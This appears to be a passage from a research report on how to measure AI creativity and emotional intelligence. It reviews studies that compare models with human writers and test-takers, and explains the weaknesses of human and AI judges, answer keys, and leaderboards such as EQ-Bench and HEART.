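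In the marketing results, Americans put OpenAI's o3 first, while Australians and Britons tended to favor DeepSeek Chat, so national tastes may have partly offset each other in the overall results. Differences between men and women explain little, since the gap between best and worst was 0.47 among men and 0.49 among women, hardly wider than the overall 0.45. The format probably matters too, because a strong model has little room to stand out in ten words, or even 50.

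### AI judges of marketing ideas

Bhat and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same 11,012 pairs. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the model didn't pick the same idea both times. They tried three sets of instructions and compared the resulting rankings with the professionals' rankings for insights, ideas and wild ideas.

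The resulting 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 and averaged 0.34. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and only five did. The instructions mattered a lot. GPT-4o's correlation with the professionals on insights was 0.17 under one set of instructions and 0.52 under another. Several AI judges put o3 near the top, while the professionals put it near the middle.

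The correlations slightly understate how well the AI judges agree with the professionals, because each uses only about a third of the professionals' votes, and chance has a large effect on a ranking from so few votes. By a rough calculation, even a judge with exactly the professionals' taste would correlate with that ranking at only about 0.8. The AI judges' average of 0.34 is still poor. All three are now well behind the leading models, and a newer model would need the same check before it could replace a panel.

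Standard creativity tests were no better at predicting the professionals' votes. The same 16 models did tasks such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and GPT-4o scored their answers. On four kinds of task, the correlation between originality scores and the professionals' ranking ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. On tasks like the inner-tube one, nearly all scores for the number and range of ideas were 5 out of 5, a ceiling effect.

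### Early contests between models and professional authors

Some of the earliest tests in which experts judged fiction found a very large gap between people and models. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established set of divergent-thinking tests, to finished short stories. Eight experts in creative writing helped design 14 yes-or-no questions under Torrance's four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration). Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Three of them assessed each story and gave a written reason for each answer.

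Professional authors wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from the same plots. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. Experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of 0.41, and more closely on the total number of tests each story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. When the researchers asked the same three models to judge the stories, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'.

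The test suited the models of 2023, but it leaves little room to score stories above the average professional level. An average professional story already passes about 12 of the 14 questions, so even a story better than any ever written could pass only about two more. A somewhat original story also gets the same single mark for originality as one unlike anything before it.

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 against a stronger human opponent, the prizewinning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each supplied 30 titles and wrote a short text for all 60. Literary critics and scholars made 5,400 assessments using criteria based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity, and Pron won clearly. The contest resembles Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, except that no tournament had established Pron as the best living novelist. If a current model won a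 rematch, it would have beaten one excellent writer in a short form, which wouldn't show that it could beat every writer.

### Trained writers and general readers

By 2025, whether AI writing ranked above human writing depended on who was judging and how the researchers had prepared the model. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same task with instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works.

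The judges were 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side without knowing which was which, then chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The trained writers included those who had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own.

| Judges and question | AI win rate, prompted | AI win rate, fine-tuned |
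|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make a preference look larger than win rates do. For general readers judging the style of the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 16.65. This is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The second is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. Those odds are therefore $\sqrt{16.65}$, or about 4.1 to 1, which is a win rate of 80%. The table's prompted column uses the same conversion. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives a higher figure for experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI, 82.7%, but it counts the majority verdict on each pair, which raises the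 percentage when most judges share a preference.

Trained writers and general readers both preferred AI writing by a narrow margin, but the trained writers agreed with each other far more. When they compared the quality of human and fine-tuned AI excerpts, the AI won only 58% of the time, but their kappa was 0.67, which means any two of them agreed on about 84% of pairs. The margin was narrow because each side often won, even though the judges largely agreed on which excerpt was better. General readers preferred prompted AI 57% of the time, but their kappa was 0.08, and two of them agreed on only about 55% of pairs. With enough votes, such a panel can establish an average preference, but it can show little about any particular piece of writing.

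This is good evidence that a fine-tuned 2024 model could imitate an author at least as well as a trained writer. The 95% interval for the trained writers' quality preference is 52% to 63%, so the advantage might be small. Han Kang and Salman Rushdie were the authors being imitated and did not compete themselves, and writing better than Rushdie would be much harder than writing better than someone imitating him.

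The excerpts were also short. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that models at the time could not sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words. Mark Lawrence, a bestselling fantasy author, ran a contest in 2025 with more famous competitors and even shorter texts. He, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron each wrote a story of about 350 words, and ChatGPT wrote four more. Lawrence (2025) estimates that the four human writers have sold about 15 million books between them. The AI stories got higher average ratings from 964 readers, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown* notes that the human writers did better in Lawrence's first contest, two years earlier.

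Lawrence expects people would easily beat AI at writing 20,000-word novellas, but he couldn't find enough authors to write them or readers to finish them. He also says the readers he can attract like books and tend to dislike very short fiction. A 350-word story gives a novelist few chances to use the skills that sell novels, just as a three-question exam gives good candidates few chances to stand out.

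Experts don't always favor human writing more than other readers do. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human scripts with scripts from two versions of an AI system. Overall they preferred the human scripts, most often because of the dialogue. But the one professional screenwriter preferred the better AI version to the human script in 9 of 15 pairs. Random choices would give a result of 9 or more about 30% of the time, so this may be luck. The readers agreed on 52% of verdicts, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

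### Stories and authorship labels

A judge who knows or suspects who wrote a story may be rating the author rather than the story. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested this in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, they gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that the author was a person or an AI, and sometimes this was false.

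Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They rated AI stories about 3% higher still when they believed a person had written them. That effect is about half the size of the difference in quality ratings and large enough to reverse a close result.

In two further experiments, 905 people read one story by a human and one by an AI, and tried to identify the human's. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with 50% by chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but knowing a lot about literature, also self-reported, didn't help, so self-reported literary expertise is a poor way to choose judges.

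With 1,682 readers, the ratings of these six stories are precise, but six stories are not a good sample of human or AI fiction. Six stories can divide into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even a result where all three AI stories outscored all three human ones would happen by chance one time in 20. A study with 60 stories and the same number of readers would be much better evidence about human and AI writing in general. Other stories have given a different result. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as those by human authors.

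The effect of labels is better established. In the same University of Florida research, labeling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings whether or not an AI had written it. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants that also found a penalty for AI labels. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found the same bias in AI judges, with labels affecting them 2.5 times as strongly as people.

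People may enjoy a story just as much even when they rate it lower. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people, telling half that AI had written it and half that Brown had. Those told it was by AI rated it lower, but they were willing to spend as much time and money on it as the others (The Conversation, *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, 2025). The amount people will pay to finish a story may be a better measure of its appeal than their ratings of its quality.

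Experts may still guess that a text is by AI when the author's name is hidden. In the study of imitated authors, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts as AI, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. They may have disliked features typical of AI writing, such as clichés, or they may have recognized the writing as AI and marked it down for that reason. Clichés and other measured features of style explained only 16% of the link, so both explanations remain possible. A simple check would be to ask the judges after each choice whether they thought either excerpt was AI, and to include some human excerpts that sound like AI.

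### Whether judges can rank work better than their own

All these tests rely on judges who can recognize work that is better than anything they could produce. If they can't, a superhuman writer will get the same ratings as a very good human one.

Many people seem able to judge work that is better than they could produce. Most readers of novels couldn't write a publishable one, but they can often tell a gripping novel from a dull one. In many other fields, too, recognizing an answer is easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. A judge of fiction has a similar advantage, because the judge only has to compare two finished texts, while the writer has to choose each sentence from countless possible ones.

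The trained writers in the 2025 study provide some evidence that writers can recognize work slightly better than their own. They had attempted the same kind of task themselves, preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to their peers' more often than not, and largely agreed about which excerpts were better. However, one would also expect these results if their training had given them the same tastes and the model had learned to satisfy those tastes.

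A large panel can make up for weak judges only if their mistakes are independent. If each of 101 judges has a 55% chance of picking the better story, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared taste lowers each judge's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding judges will lower that figure further.

Shared taste for the familiar is a serious concern because it would penalize the originality that a test of superhuman creativity is meant to measure. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly when it was published in 1851, and critics came to regard it as a masterpiece only decades after his death. The same taste would favor language models. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, said in *Il Foglio* that they learn to be an average, inoffensive sort of person who appeals to almost everyone. A model could therefore win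 a reader vote against a great writer by being easier to like.

Judges might also lose the ability to tell very good works apart. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this by multiplying the gap in quality by the judge's discrimination, $a$, as item response theory does for a question. With a gap of 1 and $a=1$, the better work wins 73% of the time, and fewer than 40 comparisons are enough to detect the difference. If $a$ falls to 0.1 for work far above the judge's level, the better work wins 52.5% of the time, and detecting the difference takes about 3,100 comparisons. The ratings would then bunch together at the top, which would look like evidence that the leading systems had stopped improving.

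Trained writers chose prompted AI for quality 27% of the time, and general readers chose it 57% of the time. This split is the most direct evidence against trusting judges in general, because the two groups can't both be right if quality is a single thing. Experts are the better choice for detecting literary ability beyond the human range, because they at least agree with one another about particular texts, while general readers are better for predicting what will be popular. Neither group has had to rank two works better than any person could write, so their success with weaker work may not carry over.

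### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test judges on work above the judges' own level but within the human range. They would collect stories by beginners, students, published authors and winners of major prizes, and ask people at each of these levels to compare them blind. If students rank published and prizewinning stories as accurately as those by beginners and students, that would show people can recognize work much better than their own. If their accuracy falls steadily once the stories are better than their own, human ratings of superhuman work would deserve little trust. The main difficulty is that prizes reflect taste as well as quality, so the researchers should use authors whose reputations have lasted.

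Acknowledged masterpieces are a useful check on any panel, provided the judges don't recognize them. General readers did badly on a similar test. In a University of Pittsburgh study, non-experts read poems by ten famous poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, and preferred the imitations (Creamer, *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans*). Since ChatGPT 3.5 was a weak 2022 chatbot, these readers' preferences very probably don't measure poetic quality at a high level. A panel of poets and critics should take the same test, with little-known poems, before anyone uses its votes to call a model superhuman.

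Delayed judgment would help separate originality from easy appeal. The same judges could compare a pair of stories on first reading and again six months later, after rereading both. A story too original to be appreciated at first should gain votes as the judges come to understand it, while a merely pleasant one should lose them. If an AI story won 50% of first comparisons and 60% of later ones, researchers would need about 380 comparisons on each occasion to detect the change. *Moby-Dick* took decades to be recognized, so a story that failed to gain votes in six months might still be great.

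Judges could also give reasons for their votes, as the experts in the Torrance-based test did. One judge might notice that a seemingly pointless scene in the first chapter changes the meaning of the ending. The others could check this against the text and vote again. If good reasons persuade many more judges to switch towards one story than towards the other, the panel can recognize merits that most of its members missed at first. A model could supply the reasons when no judge sees them. But a persuasive model might win votes for a bad story, so another model should argue for the rival story, and the judges should count only claims they can confirm in the text.

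## Emotional intelligence exams with an answer key

An exam of emotional intelligence needs no judges at marking time, because its makers fix the right answers in advance. The test-taker reads a short description of a situation and picks an answer from a list. Here is an invented question in the usual style:

> Priya and Tom applied for the same promotion, and Tom got it. At his party, Priya gives a warm toast, laughs at every joke and leaves right after the cake. What is Priya most likely to feel? (a) Joy (b) Envy (c) Relief (d) Guilt (e) Boredom

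This question tests emotional understanding. A question about managing emotion might describe the same evening and list four things Priya could do next, one of which would help her most. Psychologists call such exams ability tests, to distinguish them from questionnaires in which people rate their own skills.

The obvious answer is that Priya feels envy, but she may have applied only to please her manager and be relieved that she lost. Someone has to decide which answer to mark as correct.

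### Theory, experts and consensus

Some test makers take the answers from a psychological theory. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), published in 2008, relies on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event, including whether they wanted it and who caused it. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a question about Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The correct answer is joy, and pride is wrong, presumably because the theory reserves pride for goals that people reach by their own actions. But promotions usually reward work, so many people in Kevin's position would feel proud. Mayer and colleagues object to theory-based keys because psychologists disagree about which theory is best, and a theory that fits the evidence imperfectly will produce some wrong answers.

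Other test makers let a panel of experts decide the right answers, or let the public decide, which is called consensus scoring. The original MSCEIT had one key from 21 emotion researchers and another from 5,000 ordinary people, according to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*. Both keys gave partial credit. An answer that 75% of the group chose earned 0.75 of a mark.

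Some questions have no single right answer until someone states the goal. Fiori and colleagues give the example of hiding one's anger when a supervisor is critical. This may protect the relationship but do nothing for the employee's frustration or self-esteem. The MSCEIT 2 deals with this by naming the emotional outcome the response should achieve.

### How consensus scoring marks down a perceptive reader

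Suppose Priya feels envy, but 60% of the public choose joy because she laughed and gave a toast, and 10% choose each of the other answers. Under consensus scoring, joy earns 0.6 of a mark and envy earns 0.1.

Now imagine an exam with ten subtle questions like this one and ten plain ones. On each plain question, 80% of people choose the right answer and 5% choose each of the four wrong ones. If a share $p_k$ of the public chooses answer $k$, a random person has a probability $p_k$ of choosing it and earns $p_k$ for doing so. The average person's expected credit is therefore

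$$\sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is $0.8^2+4\times0.05^2=0.65$ on a plain question and $0.6^2+4\times0.1^2=0.40$ on a subtle one.

| Test-taker | Ten plain questions | Ten subtle questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 6.5 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Reader who is always right | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Someone who always gives the most popular answer | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

The perfect reader scores below the average person. With these numbers, that happens whenever more than a third of the questions are subtle. Adding questions that only the best can answer, the usual remedy for a ceiling effect, would therefore lower the best reader's score further.

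On a consensus-scored exam, the highest score goes to whoever best predicts how most people answer. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they should be good at this. A model could outscore every person on such an exam without noticing anything that most people miss.

An expert key has the same weakness at a higher level, since a test-taker who notices what most experts missed loses the mark. On the MSCEIT, Fiori and colleagues found that the expert key hardly differed from the public's, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across the parts of the test. On an earlier version, the correlation had been only 0.26. The researchers suspect that the test's developers sacrificed question quality to make the keys agree, and recommend keeping some questions on which experts and the public differ.

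### Where the MSCEIT discriminates

In the item response analysis described in the first section, Fiori and colleagues found that all eight sections of the MSCEIT distinguish best among people of low ability. About 13% of the questions each supplied less than 1% of the information in their section. In the sections on faces and pictures, test-takers rated how strongly each emotion was present, and the most common answer to 43 of the 50 questions was that the emotion was absent. People could therefore score highly on emotion perception by answering that every emotion was absent.

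The same kind of analysis can reveal errors in the key. If people who do well on the rest of the exam choose envy for Priya and people who do badly choose joy, the keyed answer of joy is probably wrong. Fiori and colleagues found several questions on which the experts preferred a different answer from the one the most able people tended to give. This check requires enough perceptive people in the sample, and it can't find mistakes that even they make.

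For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues replaced both keys. Eight psychologists with published research on emotion received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarizing the evidence on each branch. They answered the questions, discussed their disagreements and discarded questions that had no clear answer. The developers also removed partial credit on some video questions, which had been too easy.

The new test is still less precise for high scorers, as the first section described, and the raw scores bunch somewhat at the top. The 3,000 people in the reference sample averaged 95.9 points, with a standard deviation of 21.1. The lowest score, 32, was 3.0 standard deviations below the average. The highest, 143, was only 2.2 above it, whereas on a bell curve the best of 3,000 people would be about 3.5 above.

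However, the test leaves some room above the best human score. If each of the 83 questions is worth two points, as in a longer version of the test, the maximum is 166, which is 23 points more than anyone scored. A system that earned those points would have agreed with the eight psychologists more closely than any of the 3,000 people did, but that wouldn't show that it understood emotions better than the psychologists. Discarding disputed questions made the key more trustworthy, but it probably also removed some of the questions on which a superhuman system could have stood out.

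### Five exams and six models

The best-known comparison of people and models on these exams is *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave each of five exams ten times to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that introduced the exams.

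The last column of the table converts the models' average to a percentile rank, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve.

| Exam | Task | Source of the key | People (SD) | Models | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts | 52% (7) | 78% | above 99th |
| STEU | Name the likely emotion or its cause | Appraisal theory | 60% (13) | 78% | 92nd |
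| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions from cues in a longer story | Theory and research on emotional cues | 67% (18) | 85% | 84th |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation | Choose two helpful thoughts for a bad day at work | Research on coping | 56% (11) | 86% | above 99th |
| GECo, Management | Choose how to treat an emotional colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 45% (18) | 75% | 95th |

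None of the five exams uses consensus scoring, so the perfect reader in the example above would have done better on them. But the ranks vary widely, and the highest one is doubtful. If people had a 50% chance of answering each of 44 right-or-wrong questions correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. The scores of the students who took the STEM had a standard deviation of 7. Either the exam barely distinguished between them, or the original study scored it differently, which would make the comparison with the models unfair.

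The models' ranking also depends on which people they are compared with. For four of the five exams, the samples were mostly university students. In the second half of the study, 467 British and American adults, whose average age was in the thirties, took the same exams or shortened versions and scored 62%. On GECo Management they averaged 54%, nine points more than the earlier sample. The models would rank at about the 92nd percentile of this group. Neither sample consisted of therapists, mediators or other people who read emotions for a living, so the study compares the models with ordinary people and provides little evidence of how they compare with the best.

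The exams are also unreliable for individuals. GECo Management had a reliability of 0.49 among those adults, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the formula from the first section gives a 95% margin of about ±21 points. The models took the exam ten times, which reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts but not the effect of which 20 situations the exam includes.

A perfect score on GEMOK-Blends is only 1.8 standard deviations above the human average, so about one person in 30 would reach the maximum if scores followed a bell curve. No system can score much above the 97th percentile on this exam.

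### Later scores on the STEU

The six models are now very old, but later results on these exams are scarce. Fang and colleagues gave the STEU to 15 models in 2025. They first had nine annotators flag questions whose answers might reasonably differ between people of different backgrounds, then removed the nine of 42 questions that at least two annotators had flagged.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, answered 30 of the remaining 33 questions correctly (90.9%). Three other models answered 28 correctly. A perfect system could beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only three questions, and today's leading models may well have reached the maximum. Even Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 73%.

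Some of the models' remaining mistakes may be due to errors in the answer key. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, the six models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an agreement of 0.88. The models could share a weakness, or the key could be wrong. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people reviewed some of a model's "wrong" answers to the STEU and found that some were reasonable. If the key is wrong on some questions, a system would have to match its mistakes to score 100%.

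### Questions written by GPT-4

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five exams. They first told it the correct answers to the questions it had missed, then asked it for new questions and an answer key. To check for copying, they had 434 people compare the 105 new scenarios with the originals. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, 88% of the new scenarios averaged below 5 even against the most similar original, so most were not close copies, though many had something in common with an original. The 467 adults then each took one original exam and its new counterpart.

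The original exams and ChatGPT-4's new ones were equally difficult on average, with people answering 62% and 63% of questions correctly. Individual exams differed widely in both directions. People scored 69% on the original short version of the STEM and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, which has a clear ceiling effect. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version. The new STEU had a reliability of only 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the original, so its scores were mostly noise. People's scores on the original and new exams correlated at 0.46.

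The new GEMOK-Blends illustrates a problem with using models to write exams hard enough for superhuman systems. On several questions, only a few people chose the answer that ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. People also rated this version less clear than the original, at 74 out of 100 against 86. Most likely, the questions were confusing or the key was wrong. But a model with superhuman emotional understanding would produce the same pattern, because few people would see why its answers were right. The percentage of people who agree with the key therefore can't be used to tell a brilliant question from a bad one. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that model-written questions still need pilot studies. Such studies work for exams at the human level, but not for exams above it.

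### Perception, cognition and interaction

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an exam that leaves top scorers much more room to improve. It has 480 questions in both Chinese and English. GPT drafted many of them, and psychologists and psychotherapists revised them and set the answer key.

Three hundred of the questions have a right answer. Of these, the perception questions require a model to name, from a list of 62, an emotion that someone states or hides. The cognition questions cover predicting emotions, handling awkward social situations and grading the risk of suicide. The remaining questions test interaction. Models reply to someone in distress, and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the replies to produce Elo ratings. The table gives the English results for five of the nine models.

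| Model | Stated emotions | Hidden emotions | All questions with a key | Elo rating for replies (rank of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 57% | 1,041 (7th) |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 54% | 949 (8th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 53% | 1,079 (6th) |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 23% | 47% | 1,263 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 26% | 44% | 1,164 (2nd) |

Models that did well on the questions with an answer key often gave worse replies. Across the nine models, the two scores correlate at −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese. With so few models, the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.6, so these results don't establish that the abilities are unrelated. Still, they are a reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of how well a model comforts people.

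Some of the unevenness comes from style. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions, while the judge's rules penalized long replies, lists and stock phrases. In English, GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models at helping users regulate their emotions, where practical advice is most useful, and last at matching the user's tone.

Hidden emotions were harder than stated ones for every model, so they are promising material for a more difficult exam. In one example, Mary has caught her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and the ex-girlfriend are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. Her words are polite, but the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

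But low scores show room for improvement only if the answer key is right. All nine models did worse on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese, and GPT-5 scored 58% in Chinese but 32% in English. The psychologists had chosen the 62 emotions partly to suit Chinese, so the list may fit the English version less well. A list that long also contains near-synonyms, and a test-taker who picks a near-synonym of the keyed answer gets no credit.

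Other answers are debatable in any language. In one question, the best man at a wedding has seen the groom being unfaithful, and the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Many sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom, which the key counts as wrong, or would tell her the truth. The published results include no human scores, so they don't show whether able people would get 50% or 90%.

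### What a high score is evidence of

Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' exam answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and of how to regulate them, and that an emotionally intelligent assistant needs such knowledge. They don't claim that the models feel anything. Their summary for a general audience, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, goes further and says that solving and writing such exams reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding".

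The modest claim holds up well. The models' lead over people was larger on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, than on the STEM and STEU, which anyone can download in full, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the lead. Most of the situations that ChatGPT-4 wrote were not close copies of the originals, and people's scores on the new exams correlated with their scores on the originals. A system would probably need to know a good deal about what makes people angry, proud or afraid to do all this.

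The researchers' further suggestion that models can apply this knowledge consistently, unaffected by mood or tiredness, is much weaker. Fang and colleagues repeated the STEU with a user profile in the model's memory. The profile was unrelated to the people in the questions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 91% to 80% when the profile described a wealthy, well-connected user, and to 77% when it described a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85% to 65% and 62%. A few small models were unaffected or improved. Misjudging Kevin's feelings because of who asked about him would seem unperceptive in a person, and a high score in a blank conversation doesn't rule out this kind of error.

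The writer of an exam question has also done part of the test-taker's work by deciding which details of the situation matter and listing the right answer among the options. When a friend says "I'm fine, just busy," the listener has to suspect that something is wrong, think of possible reasons and choose a question that will help to find out. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are often more ambiguous than their exams.

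The exams are therefore more useful for ruling systems out than for ranking the best ones. A model that can't tell envy from joy in a clearly written paragraph is unlikely to do better with a real person, so a low score is a good reason to keep it off a crisis line. To make a high score more informative, researchers could repeat each question with irrelevant details added, remove the answer choices, and give the same exam to experienced therapists. Beating the therapists under those conditions would be much stronger evidence of emotional understanding than beating students at multiple choice, although the scores would still depend on how well the people who wrote the answer key understand emotions.

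## Emotional conversations ranked by judges

When listeners give their own replies instead of picking from multiple choices, no answer key can cover everything they might say, so researchers have judges compare the replies. The judges are often language models. The best-known ranking is EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard that the developer Sam Paech launched in 2023. It includes only models, while *HEART* (2026) places replies from people and models on the same scale.

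### EQ-Bench and its redesigns

The first EQ-Bench had 60 questions. For each one, the model read a dialogue and predicted how strongly a character felt various emotions. Models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

Some correlation is natural, since following a dialogue takes general ability. The models also ranged from weak to strong, which inflates correlations, as it did for AGC-Bench's creativity factor. But at a correlation of 0.97, scores on MMLU, which tests subjects such as law and chemistry, account for 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores, and measurement error could account for the rest. The EQ-Bench questions may well have required emotional understanding, but the scores are no evidence that it was a separate ability.

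Version 3, from 2025, replaced the predictions with tasks that a knowledgeable but tactless model might fail. In role-plays about parenting, relationships and work, the model states what it and the other characters think and feel before replying. In other tasks, it interprets a transcript of a conversation. One AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the results.

The judge can either mark each performance against a rubric, which costs about $1.50 per run, or compare two models to produce Elo ratings, which costs $10 to $20. The EQ-Bench documentation recommends comparisons for strong models, because the rubric is less good at telling them apart. The judge compares the models on eight criteria, including depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the reply validates or challenges the person as the scene requires. The software shortens the texts before each comparison, so a model gains less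 by writing more.

Version 4, from 2026, uses up to 120 synthetic personas, conversations of 16 turns and three AI judges. The version 3 documentation lists its reliance on a single judge as a limitation, and a panel reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. With more personas, a model's result depends less on which situations it happens to face. Longer conversations can test whether a model corrects its mistake after misreading someone, which a short exchange can't.

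On 24 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the 32 models on the site with a rating of 1,364.9. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, had 1,339.5, and the lowest-rated model had 983.1. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus 5 would win about 54% of comparisons with Opus 5.5 and 90% of those with the lowest-rated model. These percentages are approximate at best. The formula won't hold exactly if version 4 takes account of how decisively the judge preferred one model, as version 3 did, or rescales the ratings, as version 3's software could.

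The lead over Opus 5.5 is also small. Detecting a 54% win rate takes well over 1,000 independent comparisons. Three judges who each compare two models once on 120 personas produce only 360 verdicts, and these aren't independent because all three judges read the same conversations. Results against the other 30 models add information, but the order of these two models could easily be due to luck.

A more basic problem is that no person has taken the test, and no human ratings validate the ranking. So, as with Arena, a high rating doesn't show whether a system handles these conversations better or worse than an ordinary friend would.

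### People and models in the same dialogues

Researchers at the health-care AI company Hippocratic AI and three American universities built HEART to fill this gap. They started from a collection of text chats in which one crowdworker describes a problem and another, with brief training, offers support. They selected 280 moments when the person with the problem revealed distress or asked for help, and had a model rewrite 20 more dialogues to make that person hostile. For each of the 300 cases, three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians wrote the next reply, as did 16 models. Every reply had to be one to three sentences long.

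Human raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing which came from models, and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. AI judges compared replies using a rubric with five headings: sounding human, acknowledging feelings, tracking the details of the situation, moving the conversation forward, and staying within the supporter's role.

When human raters compared a person's reply with a model's, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. These figures combine weak and strong models. The table shows some of the individual results.

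| Source of the reply | Elo rating | Win rate with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,612 | 86% |
| Polaris 4.0 (Hippocratic AI) | 1,604 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,532 | 59% |
| "Best Human" | 1,510 | 53% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1,504 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,385 | 14% |
| Supporters in the original chats | 1,343 | 11% |

Eight of the 16 models rank above "Best Human", a row that appears to use the top-scoring of the three human replies to each dialogue, not the replies of the best person. The methods section confusingly calls this row "Average Human". On average, the best of three random replies beats 75% of single replies from the same group. GPT-5 therefore did better than a good reply from this pool, which isn't enough to show that it's superhuman. Even if it had beaten all 12 contributors, up to 22% of comparable people could still be better,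 by the method used earlier for human samples.

The two human rows are 167 points apart, more than the gap between GPT-5 and "Best Human". Every model beat the original supporters, who were chatting with a stranger and not trying to write the best possible reply. If their replies had been the only human baseline, even Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, would have looked better than people.

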